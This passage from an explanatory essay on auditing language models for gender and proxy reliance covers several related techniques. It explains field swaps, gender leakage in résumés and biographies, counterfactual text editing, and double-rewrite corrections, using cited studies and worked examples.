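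Earlier models were also sensitive to such details. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on artificial data. Renaming the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the size of the prediction error by as much as 82%. Switching from sentences to JSON, a common data format, changed the error of a fine-tuned version by 24% in one test.

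In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models real loan applications in several formats, from "sex: female" in a list to "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The format affected both accuracy and the gap between men and women. These are group gaps, so they don't measure reliance directly. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, had no gap in any of three countries when the applications were in JSON. Azime and colleagues note that models often approved or rejected nearly everyone, which probably explains the lack of a gap. A model that gives everyone the same answer will also show no change when a field is swapped, so the auditor should check that its answers vary before treating a zero as evidence that it doesn't rely on the attribute.

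The audit therefore has to use the company's own template. In a separate test with six fields, Wu and Xiao measured a reliance of 14 points with biomarker names and 6 points with social names. An auditor who tidied up the field names before testing could miss more than half of the effect.

### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tried the method on real records of diabetes patients leaving hospital. Sonnet chose which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. The true rule used nine clinical fields, with weights taken from recorded readmissions. The proxies were the patient's payer (the insurer or programme that covers the bill) and the source of admission, neither of which had any weight in the rule. The prompt omitted race, which Wu and Xiao used only to replace each patient's payer and admission source with values typical of a clinically similar patient of the other race,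 Black or white.

Over 1,200 pairs, the average effect was 0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 1.3 from the regression. The smaller estimate is less reassuring than it looks because the swap often changed nothing. Only 379 of the 1,200 patients received a different payer or admission source, and only 42 moved into or out of the group who were covered by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or paid for themselves.

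Wu and Xiao also tested a stronger change, switching the payer of every chosen patient from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid. They changed the rule so that being on Medicaid or paying for oneself raised the risk score, and relabelled the eighty examples to match. A decision-maker who knew the new rule would have moved by 10.4 points, but Sonnet moved by 40.3. So the model can use the payer field heavily, even though the first test found almost no effect. The tests differ in more than the strength of the swap, so they don't establish why the first result was so small. But an auditor who reports a result near zero should also report how many records the swap altered.

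### Warranted and unwarranted reliance

The size of an effect doesn't show whether it is warranted. Qwen's effect is 25 points with worthless proxies, all of it excess, and 30 points with strong proxies, of which only about 7 are excess, based on the regression.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of field names against a prompt that keeps the template but replaces the names with neutral identifiers such as "feature_001". In published results for one credit dataset, a language model ranked borrowers better with the original field names than with altered ones, by 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests the original names help. The model scored 0.13 higher with the values alone than with the original names, but removing the names also removed the rest of the template, so this difference can't be attributed to the names alone.

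To set a reference for a proxy in a hiring audit, such as the length of career breaks, the auditor can follow Wu and Xiao:

1. Fit a regression to past applicants whose later performance is known, using the same fields as the prompt.
2. Make the same swap in the regression's inputs and in the language model's prompts.
3. Report the difference between the two effects, with an interval.

If the prompt contains labelled examples, the regression should use those examples and no others, so that both methods have the same evidence.

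The result depends on the choice of regression. Wu and Xiao call theirs "a specific learner, not a unique standard", and a more flexible method might support more or less reliance given the same data. The outcomes can also be biased. If managers underrate women who return from a career break, breaks will predict low ratings, and reliance on breaks will count as warranted.

### When any use of a proxy is wrong

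Some people would reject the comparison with a regression. They think certain characteristics should not influence a decision, however well they predict the outcome, so they would accept only zero as the reference value.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formalize this view in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if its predictions have the same distribution whatever value someone sets the proxy to. The definition doesn't involve accuracy, and it doesn't determine which variables count as proxies. People have to decide which consequences of gender should not affect the prediction.

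A field swap doesn't test this definition exactly, because setting a proxy in the real world also changes whatever the proxy causes. Suppose that studying computer science gives people more programming experience, and that a hiring model's score depends on experience but not on degree subject. Swapping the subject field would have no effect on the score, but the model would still fail the definition, because a different degree would have led to different experience. A swap can also show an effect when the model satisfies the definition. If each unit of a proxy P adds 0.5 to another field X, and a model scores applicants by X − 0.5P, the two effects of P cancel and the model satisfies the definition. But raising P alone in the prompt by one unit lowers the score by 0.5. To test the definition, the auditor would have to update the dependent fields as well, which requires knowing how the fields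 affect each other.

European law takes a similar position in some cases. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that an employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion disadvantages one group, by showing that the criterion is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination, which includes using criteria "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, generally allows no such defence. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. It has also ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims.

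For a criterion of this kind, the regression is irrelevant and a field swap is useful evidence. Weerts and colleagues divide the legal test into proxy capacity, which is how closely the criterion is tied to the characteristic, and proxy use, which is whether the criterion affects the outcome. The swap measures only proxy use, so the auditor has to establish capacity separately, and the courts have not made clear how close the tie must be. In one British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because only men could lose out. A rule against career breaks would more likely count as indirect discrimination, because men take career breaks too. Evidence about how well breaks predict performance could then help the employer's defence.

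Predictive value can also be a reason to object to a proxy. Weerts and colleagues discuss a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which proxy discrimination occurs when an input predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic does. In their car insurance example, women drive more safely than men and so make fewer claims. If women are also more likely to work part-time, an insurer's model may use part-time work to predict claims. A regression on the same data would support this use, even though part-time work predicts claims only because it reveals gender. An auditor who knows each person's gender can check for this by adding gender to the reference regression. If the weight on part-time work then falls to around zero, its predictive value probably came from gender, and the original regression is the wrong standard for anyone who objects to using gender.

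## Why free text has no column to permute

A biography has no gender field to switch, and some of the words that convey gender also convey information the auditor wants to keep, such as a degree or a career break.

The definition of model reliance shows where the difficulty arises. For a table, e_switch is the expected loss of f(G_a, X_b), the prediction from applicant b's record with applicant a's gender in it. For a biography T, the gender it conveys is a function of the whole text, g(T). The model accepts only texts, so the auditor needs a rule r that takes b's biography and a gender and returns a new biography:

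e_switch = E[L(f(r(T_b, g(T_a))), Y_b)].

In a table, the rule r is to overwrite the entry, which is so simple that nobody mentions it. Text allows many possible rules, and MR depends on which one is chosen, so two auditors can get different values for the same model and the same applicants without either making a mistake.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a similar problem. It divides a text into the attribute under study and "non-focal language", which is everything else. Researchers can only approximate the non-focal language, and a poor approximation biases the estimated effect of the attribute.

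### Five units tried on one biography

Consider two invented applicants:

- "Anna Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. She joined a battery company in 2014, took a year of parental leave in 2019 and now leads its testing laboratory."
- "After six years in the navy, Mark Olsen retrained as an engineer. He now manages his company's safety tests."

Wellesley is a women's college. The table shows what happens to Anna's biography under five ways of applying the shuffle.

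| Unit | Anna's biography afterwards |
|---|---|
| Eighth word, swapped with Mark's | "Anna Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. Olsen joined a battery company…" |
| First name and pronoun, swapped | "Mark Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. He joined a battery company…" |
| First name and pronoun, deleted | "Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. joined a battery company…" |
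| One number in the model's representation, swapped | No text |
| Whole text, swapped | Mark's biography |

Swapping words by position treats the eighth word of each biography as a column, but that word is a pronoun in Anna's biography and a surname in Mark's, so the swap doesn't exchange their genders. It also turns Mark's first sentence into "After six years in the navy, Mark She retrained as an engineer." The last nine words of Anna's biography have no counterpart in Mark's.

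Swapping first names and pronouns produces readable text but leaves Anna's women's college in place. If her score changes, the reason could be gender, or that a man with a degree from a women's college looks like a mistake. If her score stays the same, the model may still have inferred from the college that she is a woman. Suppose a model deducts 10 points multiplied by the probability that the applicant is a woman. If that probability is 0.99 for the original text and 0.6 after the swap, the swap raises the score by only 3.9 points, although the model deducted 9.9 points from the original.

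Some models may respond to a person's college and not to their name. *Invisible Signals* (Buyreu Real, 2025) describes a recruiting tool that marked down graduates of women-only colleges and that Amazon later abandoned. Swapping names and pronouns could have missed this penalty.

The auditor could also replace the college, but "Wellesley College" indicates both Anna's gender and the quality of her chemistry degree, so any replacement may change both. Parental leave is harder to handle because men take it too, and someone has to decide whether it belongs to gender or to the rest of the record. Until someone chooses a replacement college and decides how to treat the leave, "switch gender and keep the rest" has no definite meaning.

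Software can help with grouping words, but not with that decision. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Replacing only the token "Palm" would probably produce a city that doesn't exist, so they recommend replacing the whole name with another real city's. They also suggest treating a name and its pronoun as one unit. Their method works well for this sentence because the user writes it as a template with slots for name, city, job and pronoun, like the fields of a form, whereas Anna's biography has no such slots.

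Deleting the name and pronoun breaks the grammar and measures something different from permutation. Permutation gives each applicant someone else's gender, while deletion only makes gender less explicit. The model may then assume a default gender. In the student report *Bias Aware AI*, Saran and George replaced pronouns in biographies with "they" and asked LLaMA-2 to guess each person's gender and explain its guess. In 12% of the sampled explanations, it treated "they" as a sign that the person was a man.

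The numbers inside a language model come in lists of fixed length, so their positions correspond between applicants. But there may be no single number that stands for gender, and a list that mixes Anna's numbers with Mark's may not represent any possible text. Removing a direction associated with gender may also leave gender predictable from the remaining numbers. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, compared ordinary word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, with a version that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. They measured how well a classifier could predict gender from each version using the AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.68 with the ordinary embeddings and 0.67 with the altered ones.

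Swapping whole biographies avoids broken text, but it changes experience, education and everything else along with gender. The resulting MR measures how much the model relies on the biography as a whole. A model that ignored gender and judged only experience could still have a high MR.

### How much gender survives the removal of names and pronouns

Leaving the college in place can matter because text can still reveal a protected attribute after names and pronouns are deleted. Classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on biographies stripped in this way identified gender about two times in three, and later studies of other kinds of text have often found more leakage. Some researchers have assumed instead that such cues are usually weak. *What's in a Name?* (2019) found that a method for reducing bias helped less on biographies without names and pronouns than on the originals, and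 suggested that the deletions had probably removed most of the information about race and gender.

Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They paired men and women with similar skills, experience and education, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising male and female occupations. On these pairs, a simple classifier based on word frequencies predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.85. Removing names and contact details lowered this to 0.78, and also removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made no further difference. A stronger classifier that uses context reached 0.82 on the same stripped text. Its best cues included "Wellesley" and "ballet" for women and "scout" and "forklift" for men.

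They then deleted the words that this classifier relied on most. They had to delete 40,000 words before its AUROC fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Even this may overstate how much gender information they removed, because they didn't retrain the classifier, and a new one might have found cues in the remaining words. Once they had deleted enough words to push the AUROC below about 0.7, a separate model became worse at predicting which applicants would get a callback. Many of the words that reveal gender evidently also help predict callbacks.

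Differences in occupation explain only part of the leakage. In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on work summaries from 6.9 million anonymised Chinese résumés. The model predicted gender with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they balanced the men and women by occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72%. Accuracy was also lower for applicants with advanced degrees, perhaps because education makes people's writing more uniform.

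Language models can add gender cues of their own when they write résumés. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined 30 real job-matching profiles with 40 names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. They then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still predict whether the prompt had contained a man's or a woman's name, with 82.5% accuracy for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B.

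The strongest cue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. In the men's résumés, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered alternative, "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau". Leininger and colleagues had merged these two forms into one, but the choice between the merged form and "Fachkraft" still revealed the gender. There were only 30 profiles, so the particular words may not generalise, but the result shows that an auditor can't list every gendered word in advance, since few people would have put "Fachkraft" on such a list.

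Grammar can also reveal gender. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations, then tested how well a classifier could identify the main character's gender. Deleting names and direct gender terms reduced the classifier's AUROC by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and by 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by less than 0.04 in French. French nouns and adjectives often have masculine and feminine forms, so swapping only names and pronouns would leave much of the sentence in the wrong gender.

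A classifier's accuracy can overstate leakage. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) masked the applicants' names in 8,992 letters and changed all male terms to female ones. Their best classifier's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 63.3%, which they describe as well above chance. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "man" would have been 69% accurate. The average of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men is a fairer measure. It was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edited letters still contained some information about gender, but not much.

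Saran and George's figures also need to be compared with the share of men in each dataset. With names, pronouns and gendered nouns removed, LLaMA-2 correctly identified gender in 82.8% of one set of Wikipedia biographies, but 83% of the people in that set were men. Their results for *New York Times* obituaries are more convincing, because BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they trained for the task, was 96.4% accurate on a set that was 82% male. Even the word "air" was a cue for men in the obituaries, because it often appeared in "air force".

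Leakage shows only that a hiring model could use the remaining cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether language models can detect such cues and whether the cues affect hiring decisions. The study took 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore, such as building PCs for men and baking for women. Language models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, hiring decisions favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. Decisions differed less by gender than by ethnicity. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical markers on purpose, so real résumés probably reveal less. But an audit that only switches names could not be run on these résumés, because they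 contain no names.

### Why matching similar texts does not help

Conditional model reliance switches gender only between applicants who match on everything else. Applying it to biographies without writing new text would require pairs of real biographies that differ only in gender, so that each could serve as the switched version of the other.

Two applicants almost never have matching biographies. Suppose an auditor reduces each biography to 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the applicants. Two random applicants match on all 20 about once in a million pairs. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, so the auditor would find on average about one match in every two such pools. With 30 facts, the average falls to about one match in 2,000 pools. Real biographies contain far more detail, which makes matches even rarer.

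Even if matches were plentiful, gender leakage would make most of them useless, because the matched applicants would usually have the same gender. Suppose "everything else" means the text without names and pronouns, and an applicant with that text is a woman with probability p. Two applicants with the same stripped text then have different genders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and 2% when p is 0.99.

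If a classifier can identify gender from the stripped text with accuracy A, and does at least as well as guessing, then on average at most a fraction 2A(1 − A) of the matched switches can change the applicant's gender. For the Gemini résumés, where accuracy is 87.7%, the limit is about 22%, compared with 50% for unrestricted switching. As A approaches 1, nearly every applicant receives the gender they already had, so CMR approaches 1 for any model, as it did with the duplicate gender column.

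The other ways of estimating CMR have the same problem. Weighting can use pairs that don't match, but it needs the model's prediction for one applicant's gender combined with another applicant's text, and the auditor doesn't know how to write that combination. Switching residuals requires a numerical input.

Looser matching produces more pairs but leaves gender cues in the text. Parasurama and Sedoc paired people with the same degree and field, similar skills, and experience within two years of each other. This matching reduced the AUROC of their simple gender classifier only from 0.88 to 0.85. A difference in a hiring model's scores within such pairs would therefore still be a group gap and wouldn't show that the model relies on gender.

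*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* assesses this kind of error in terms of fidelity, which is how well the approximation captures the rest of the text, and overlap, which is whether comparable texts exist with and without the attribute. A more detailed description of each biography improves fidelity but leaves fewer comparable texts.

### What broken text does to a model

Swapping by position and deleting words both produce text that differs from what the model saw in training. To find out which words matter, researchers often delete them anyway and measure how much the model's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the deletion causes the fall, since nothing else has changed. They object that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on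 accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights, whereas people expect an importance score to show what the model learned from its data.

Suppressing a word can make its importance score arbitrary, as in the case of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker and comparing the two predictions. The marker never appeared in training, so the model has not learned how to label it and its prediction for the marker is arbitrary. Every word's importance score depends on that same prediction.

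Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

- replacing them with the blank marker;
- deleting them and closing the gap;
- setting the numbers that represent them to zero;
- preventing the rest of the model from using them;
- averaging the predictions over substitutes suggested by another language model.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They removed the same words with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Using the blank marker and blocking the words gave the highest accuracy. Setting the numbers to zero was up to 10 points less accurate than the best method, and averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points less accurate. The result of an audit that deletes words therefore depends partly on the deletion method.

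Their remedy was to include texts with missing words in the training data. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points on normal text across six datasets. It also changed the importance scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but only 32 in the retrained ones. The remedy is of little use in an audit because it produces a different model from the one the company uses.

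An auditor might instead use software that assigns each word an importance score, and check the gendered words' scores. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on 1,610 sentences, each in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differed only in gendered words. They trained versions of BERT to tell the three apart, so only the gendered words could help. When the versions differed only in the words for the sentence's subject, the trained models were 90% to 99% accurate, yet most methods gave those words less than a quarter of the total importance. In one sentence, a method gave a high score to the name "Bella".

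The methods may have described the model accurately despite their low scores. BERT may have associated "Bella" with women before this training and still responded to the name afterward. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't tell whether a surprising score reflects real bias in the model or something else. These sentences are also an easy case, because the researchers knew every word that mattered. For Anna's biography, even with perfect scores for each word, the auditor would still have to decide how much of the score for "Wellesley" is due to gender and how much to the degree.

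Large language models cope with misspellings and missing words much better than BERT does, so they probably suffer less from the problem that Hase and colleagues measured. But even when a model can interpret the altered text, its score can change for reasons unrelated to gender, and that change would look like reliance on gender. The score might fall because "Mark She retrained as an engineer" looks carelessly written, or because "Mark Becker" has a degree from a women's college, which looks invented.

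A model's tolerance of missing words can also hide reliance. A model that is better at filling gaps can more easily infer Anna's gender from the college after the auditor deletes her name and pronoun. Her score may then hardly change, even if the model depends heavily on gender.

To separate the effect of gender from the effect of awkward text, the auditor could make an equally awkward change that keeps the gender the same. In Anna's biography, replacing "She" with "Her" breaks the grammar but still indicates a woman. If that lowers her score as much as replacing "She" with "Olsen" does, the auditor has no evidence that gender caused the drop. The comparison assumes that the awkwardness of each change affects the score equally, which is hard to check. A fluent rewrite of the whole biography would avoid that assumption.

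## Editing the text instead of permuting it

An auditor has to produce a new text to change the gender of the person in a biography. The rule r in the formula for e_switch then becomes an editor, which takes a biography and a gender and returns a counterfactual text. The editor can be a person, a word list or a language model. A good editor produces fluent sentences, so the audited model no longer scores broken text. But editors differ in what else they change, and the audit's result depends on those changes.

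### Causal concept effects

Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a quantity that an auditor can estimate from such texts. They worked with image classifiers, but the definition also suits biographies. The causal concept effect of gender on a model f is

CaCE = E[f(T) | do(G = man)] − E[f(T) | do(G = woman)].

Here T is a text, and "do" means that someone sets the gender in the process that generates the text. If they instead selected existing texts about men and women, the result would be the group gap. Goyal, Shalit and Kim compare two values at a time when a concept, such as race, has more than two.

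The individual causal concept effect is the same comparison for one text. If a woman's biography scores 71 and the version about a man scores 74, the individual effect is 3 points. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by holding fixed all the random influences on the original text, so that only the concept and its consequences can differ.

An auditor can estimate the average effect by scoring both versions of n biographies:

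CaCE ≈ (1/n) × Σ [f(r(T_i, man)) − f(r(T_i, woman))].

This measure keeps the sign of each prediction change, so positive and negative changes can cancel in the average, and the auditor should also report the average absolute change.

### A text version of model reliance

When the true outcomes are known, the auditor can also use the edited texts in the formula for e_switch to calculate MR. As with a gender column, two scores per applicant are enough, but the auditor also needs one edited text per applicant.

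Unintended changes by the editor can raise MR even when the model ignores gender. Suppose such a model's errors on the original biographies average zero, and its expected squared error is 100. The editor corrects typos while changing the gender, which raises the score of every edited text by 5 points. The loss on the edited texts is 100 + 5² = 125. In a balanced pool, half of the random draws give applicants their own gender, and the auditor leaves those texts unchanged. So e_switch is 112.5 and MR is 1.125. A larger sample would not remove this bias, because the editor corrects typos in every sample.

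The formula also uses the applicant's true outcome, Y_b, as the correct answer for the edited text. That is reasonable if only the first name changes. If the editor also adds two years of experience, the applicant's actual performance is no longer a fair standard for the new text. MR therefore makes sense only for edits that leave the qualifications unchanged. The causal concept effect doesn't have this restriction because it doesn't use outcomes.

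### Four kinds of edit

The invented biography of Anna Becker, who studied at a women's college and took a year of parental leave, shows how much the choice of edit matters.

| Edit | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Swap the name | "Thomas Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. She joined a battery company in 2014, took a year of parental leave in 2019…" |
| Swap all explicit markers | "Thomas Becker studied chemistry at Wellesley College. He joined a battery company in 2014, took a year of parental leave in 2019…" |
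| Have a language model rewrite the text | "Thomas Becker studied chemistry at Amherst College. He joined a battery company in 2014, took a year of parental leave in 2019…" |
| Generate a text from a causal model | "Thomas Becker studied chemistry at Amherst College. He joined a battery company in 2014 and now directs its research." |

A name swap changes only the name, so it works best when nothing else in the text indicates gender. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by using synthetic profiles with no pronouns, ages or locations, and no schools or employers that hint at a group. In most real biographies, a new name will conflict with some other detail, such as a pronoun.

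Names also signal more than gender. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name can mix ancestry and class with other cultural cues. Morla and colleagues measured this by asking ten volunteers to rate 30 names with no profile attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97.3% of the time. They also rated the Black-coded names as lower in social status 56% of the time, but never the White-coded names. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic-coded names, they assumed the person was born abroad.

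Language models make similar associations, to varying degrees. Of the four models that Morla and colleagues tested, one associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower status, while another associated none of them with it. If a model scores Lakisha Washington below Greg Walsh, the reason could be gender, race, class or some combination.

To isolate gender, an auditor can compare names that share a surname and a racial association, such as Emily Walsh and Greg Walsh. Morla and colleagues built their lists this way. First names can still differ in familiarity or in the class they suggest, so the auditor should use several for each gender. With only one, an effect specific to the name "Emily" would look like an effect of gender.

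An auditor could instead state the gender outright, but a model may respond differently to a label than to a name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suggest that a label may make a model answer more cautiously, because developers train models to be careful with protected attributes. They gave four models the same six pain cases with race and sex either stated or implied by a name. Neither version produced a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

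Other evidence suggests that the choice of cue does matter. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau et al., 2026) compared several cues for the same groups. According to Young and Matthews, the study used 14.8 million prompts, and the cues changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Estimates of bias differed in size and direction. An audit result therefore applies to the cue tested, so an auditor should use the cue that appears in the company's real texts.

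Swapping all explicit markers avoids contradictions such as "Thomas… She". The simplest tool is a word list, which *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used to replace gendered words in student essays before comparing language models' feedback. But a word list isn't enough to determine whether "her" should become "his" or "him", or which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to.

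Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a language model to make such edits, using about 100,000 pairs of original and hand-edited texts. The model changes one person's gender and every reference to that person. For example, "he is Henry's favorite doctor" becomes "she is Henry's favorite doctor". Henry stays a man, and words that are only associated with a gender, such as "doctor", don't change. The edits can still introduce factual errors, as in one passage where Queen Victoria became King Victor, whose future husband was Albert.

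A marker swap also misses cues in ordinary prose. *Beyond the Name* (2026) constructed 620 versions of 20 résumés, varying only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. It notes that software can't extract such cues field by field because they are spread across descriptive sentences.

A language model can rewrite these cues too, if the auditor asks it to change the person's gender and nothing else. The auditor can limit the changes by first having a model mark the passages that convey gender. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for other concepts. It extracts short quotations as evidence of a concept, then instructs the editor to edit those passages and preserve the text's length, style and errors.

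Even careful rewrites introduce unintended changes. *VoirDire* (2026) separates accidental changes to the content under assessment from other unintended changes, and advises keeping both small relative to the intended change. This is difficult for gender. Chupilkin found an average effect of gender on hiring scores of only 0.37 points out of 100, so an editor that shifted scores by a single point could hide it.

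The last option is to generate both texts from a causal model, which is a set of equations for how characteristics such as gender, education and experience affect each other. Toker and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Draw a value for each characteristic, using the equations and some random numbers.
2. Have GPT-4o write a text from those values, an outline and a few invented personal details.
3. Set gender to its other value and recalculate everything that depends on it, with the same random numbers.
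4. Have GPT-4o write a new text from the new values, with the same outline and personal details.

Gender and all its consequences change, while the characteristics that don't depend on gender stay the same. An auditor can't make these changes for a real applicant, because nobody knows the equations or random numbers behind that person's career.

### Should the consequences of gender change too?

Suppose a model deducts 2 points for being a woman and 5 points for a career gap, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men in a pool have gaps. If the auditor rewrites the women's biographies as men's and leaves the gaps in place, their average score rises by 2 points, which is the direct effect of gender. If the auditor also removes enough gaps to match the men's rate, the average rises by another 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, making the total effect 3 points.

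Career gaps are a mediator here because gender affects them and they affect the score. The editor holds mediators fixed to measure a direct effect and lets them change to measure a total effect.

A model that ignored gender but penalised gaps would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1 point. The direct effect shows whether a model relies on gender. The total effect helps show how much the model passes on disadvantages that arise elsewhere, but estimating it requires an assumption about how many gaps the women would have had as men.

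In the equations that Toker and colleagues use for CVs, gender affects the candidate's quality only through education. Changing a woman to a man adds 0.4 to a number that the program rounds to one of four education levels, from high school to doctorate. Education then affects work experience, volunteering and certificates. If a hiring model rewarded degrees and did not use gender, changing the gender would still affect its output for these CVs.

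Some details are hard to classify. A women's college signals gender, but choosing one may also be a consequence of gender. An auditor can report results both with the college changed and with it left alone. If the results differ a lot, readers should know that the conclusion depends on how the college is classified.

### Rewriting twice

Language models often make corrections nobody asked for when they edit a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o corrected typos in film reviews when asked to change something else. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses, often to guide its training. A hiring model also turns a text into a number, so their remedy applies to biographies too.

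The remedy is to rewrite the text, rewrite it back, and compare the two rewrites. The original drops out of the comparison, and both remaining texts have been tidied. The effect of being described as a man is then

- f(r(r(T, woman), man)) − f(r(T, woman)) for a man's biography, and
- f(r(T, man)) − f(r(r(T, man), woman)) for a woman's.

Averaging over all applicants gives an estimate of the causal concept effect. The auditor should also report the averages for men's and women's biographies separately, because they can differ.

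Suppose a hiring model adds 1 point for men, tidying the text adds 2 points, and 80% of the applicants are men. The single-rewrite method compares each original text with its first rewrite.

| Biographies | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (80%) | 70 | 71 | 72 | 70 − 71 = −1 | 72 − 71 = 1 |
| Women (20%) | 69 | 72 | 71 | 72 − 69 = 3 | 72 − 71 = 1 |

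The average from one rewrite is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which suggests that the model slightly favours women. Two rewrites give the correct answer of 1. With equal numbers of men and women, the errors from one rewrite would cancel, but only if tidying had the same effect on both groups.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the editor's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the editor is as likely to fix a typo when writing about a man as when writing about a woman. The second is additivity, meaning these changes add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the concept.

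They tested the method on a concept that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that do. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the review with its first rewrite would put the effect at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as they added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

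Another test measured how a review's length affects a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The test varied how often long reviews were positive. As this proportion changed, the estimate from simply comparing long and short reviews changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate changed a little, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

The correction also mattered for widely used reward models, where comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than rewriting twice did. The "length bias" that people attribute to these models may therefore come largely from their test data. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

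The same idea can correct MR. The auditor scores every biography after rewriting and uses the twice-rewritten text wherever an applicant keeps their own gender. In the earlier example with typos, both losses become 125 and MR is 1, the correct value. The ratio then describes the model's performance on tidied biographies, which may differ from its performance on real ones.

### When the correction fails for gender

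A language model may write differently about men and women, which breaks the assumption about direction. Leininger and colleagues found such differences in résumés written by language models. In Qwen's résumés, "ergebnisorientiert", German for "goal-oriented", was one of the words that helped reveal the gender of the name. If an editor added this word only to men's biographies, and a hiring model gave 2 points for it but ignored gender, the double rewrite would show a 2-point advantage for men. The extra points would come from the editor's wording, and rewriting again would not remove them.

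Additivity fails if the model judges the same behaviour differently in men and women. For example, a model might deduct 3 points from women who write assertively and treat everyone else alike. If 20% of the original biographies are assertive, the average advantage for men is 0.6 points. An editor that makes every text assertive would raise that advantage to 3 points. The comparison would look sound because the male and female versions would be equally assertive, but the result would not describe the original applicants, most of whom don't write assertively.

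Rewriting twice can also erase a cue that the model relies on. If the editor changes Wellesley to Amherst when it makes Anna a man, it may leave Amherst in place when it changes her back. Neither rewrite would then mention a women's college, so the audit would miss a penalty for graduates of such colleges. The audit would also miss the penalty if the editor left Wellesley in both versions, because both would then mention a women's college.

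Finally, some texts don't express the concept, so the editor has nothing to reverse. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, and the final question was about clothes that were "frustratingly square". A biography that gives no sign of gender poses a similar problem, since the editor has to invent a gender.

### Testing the methods on known effects

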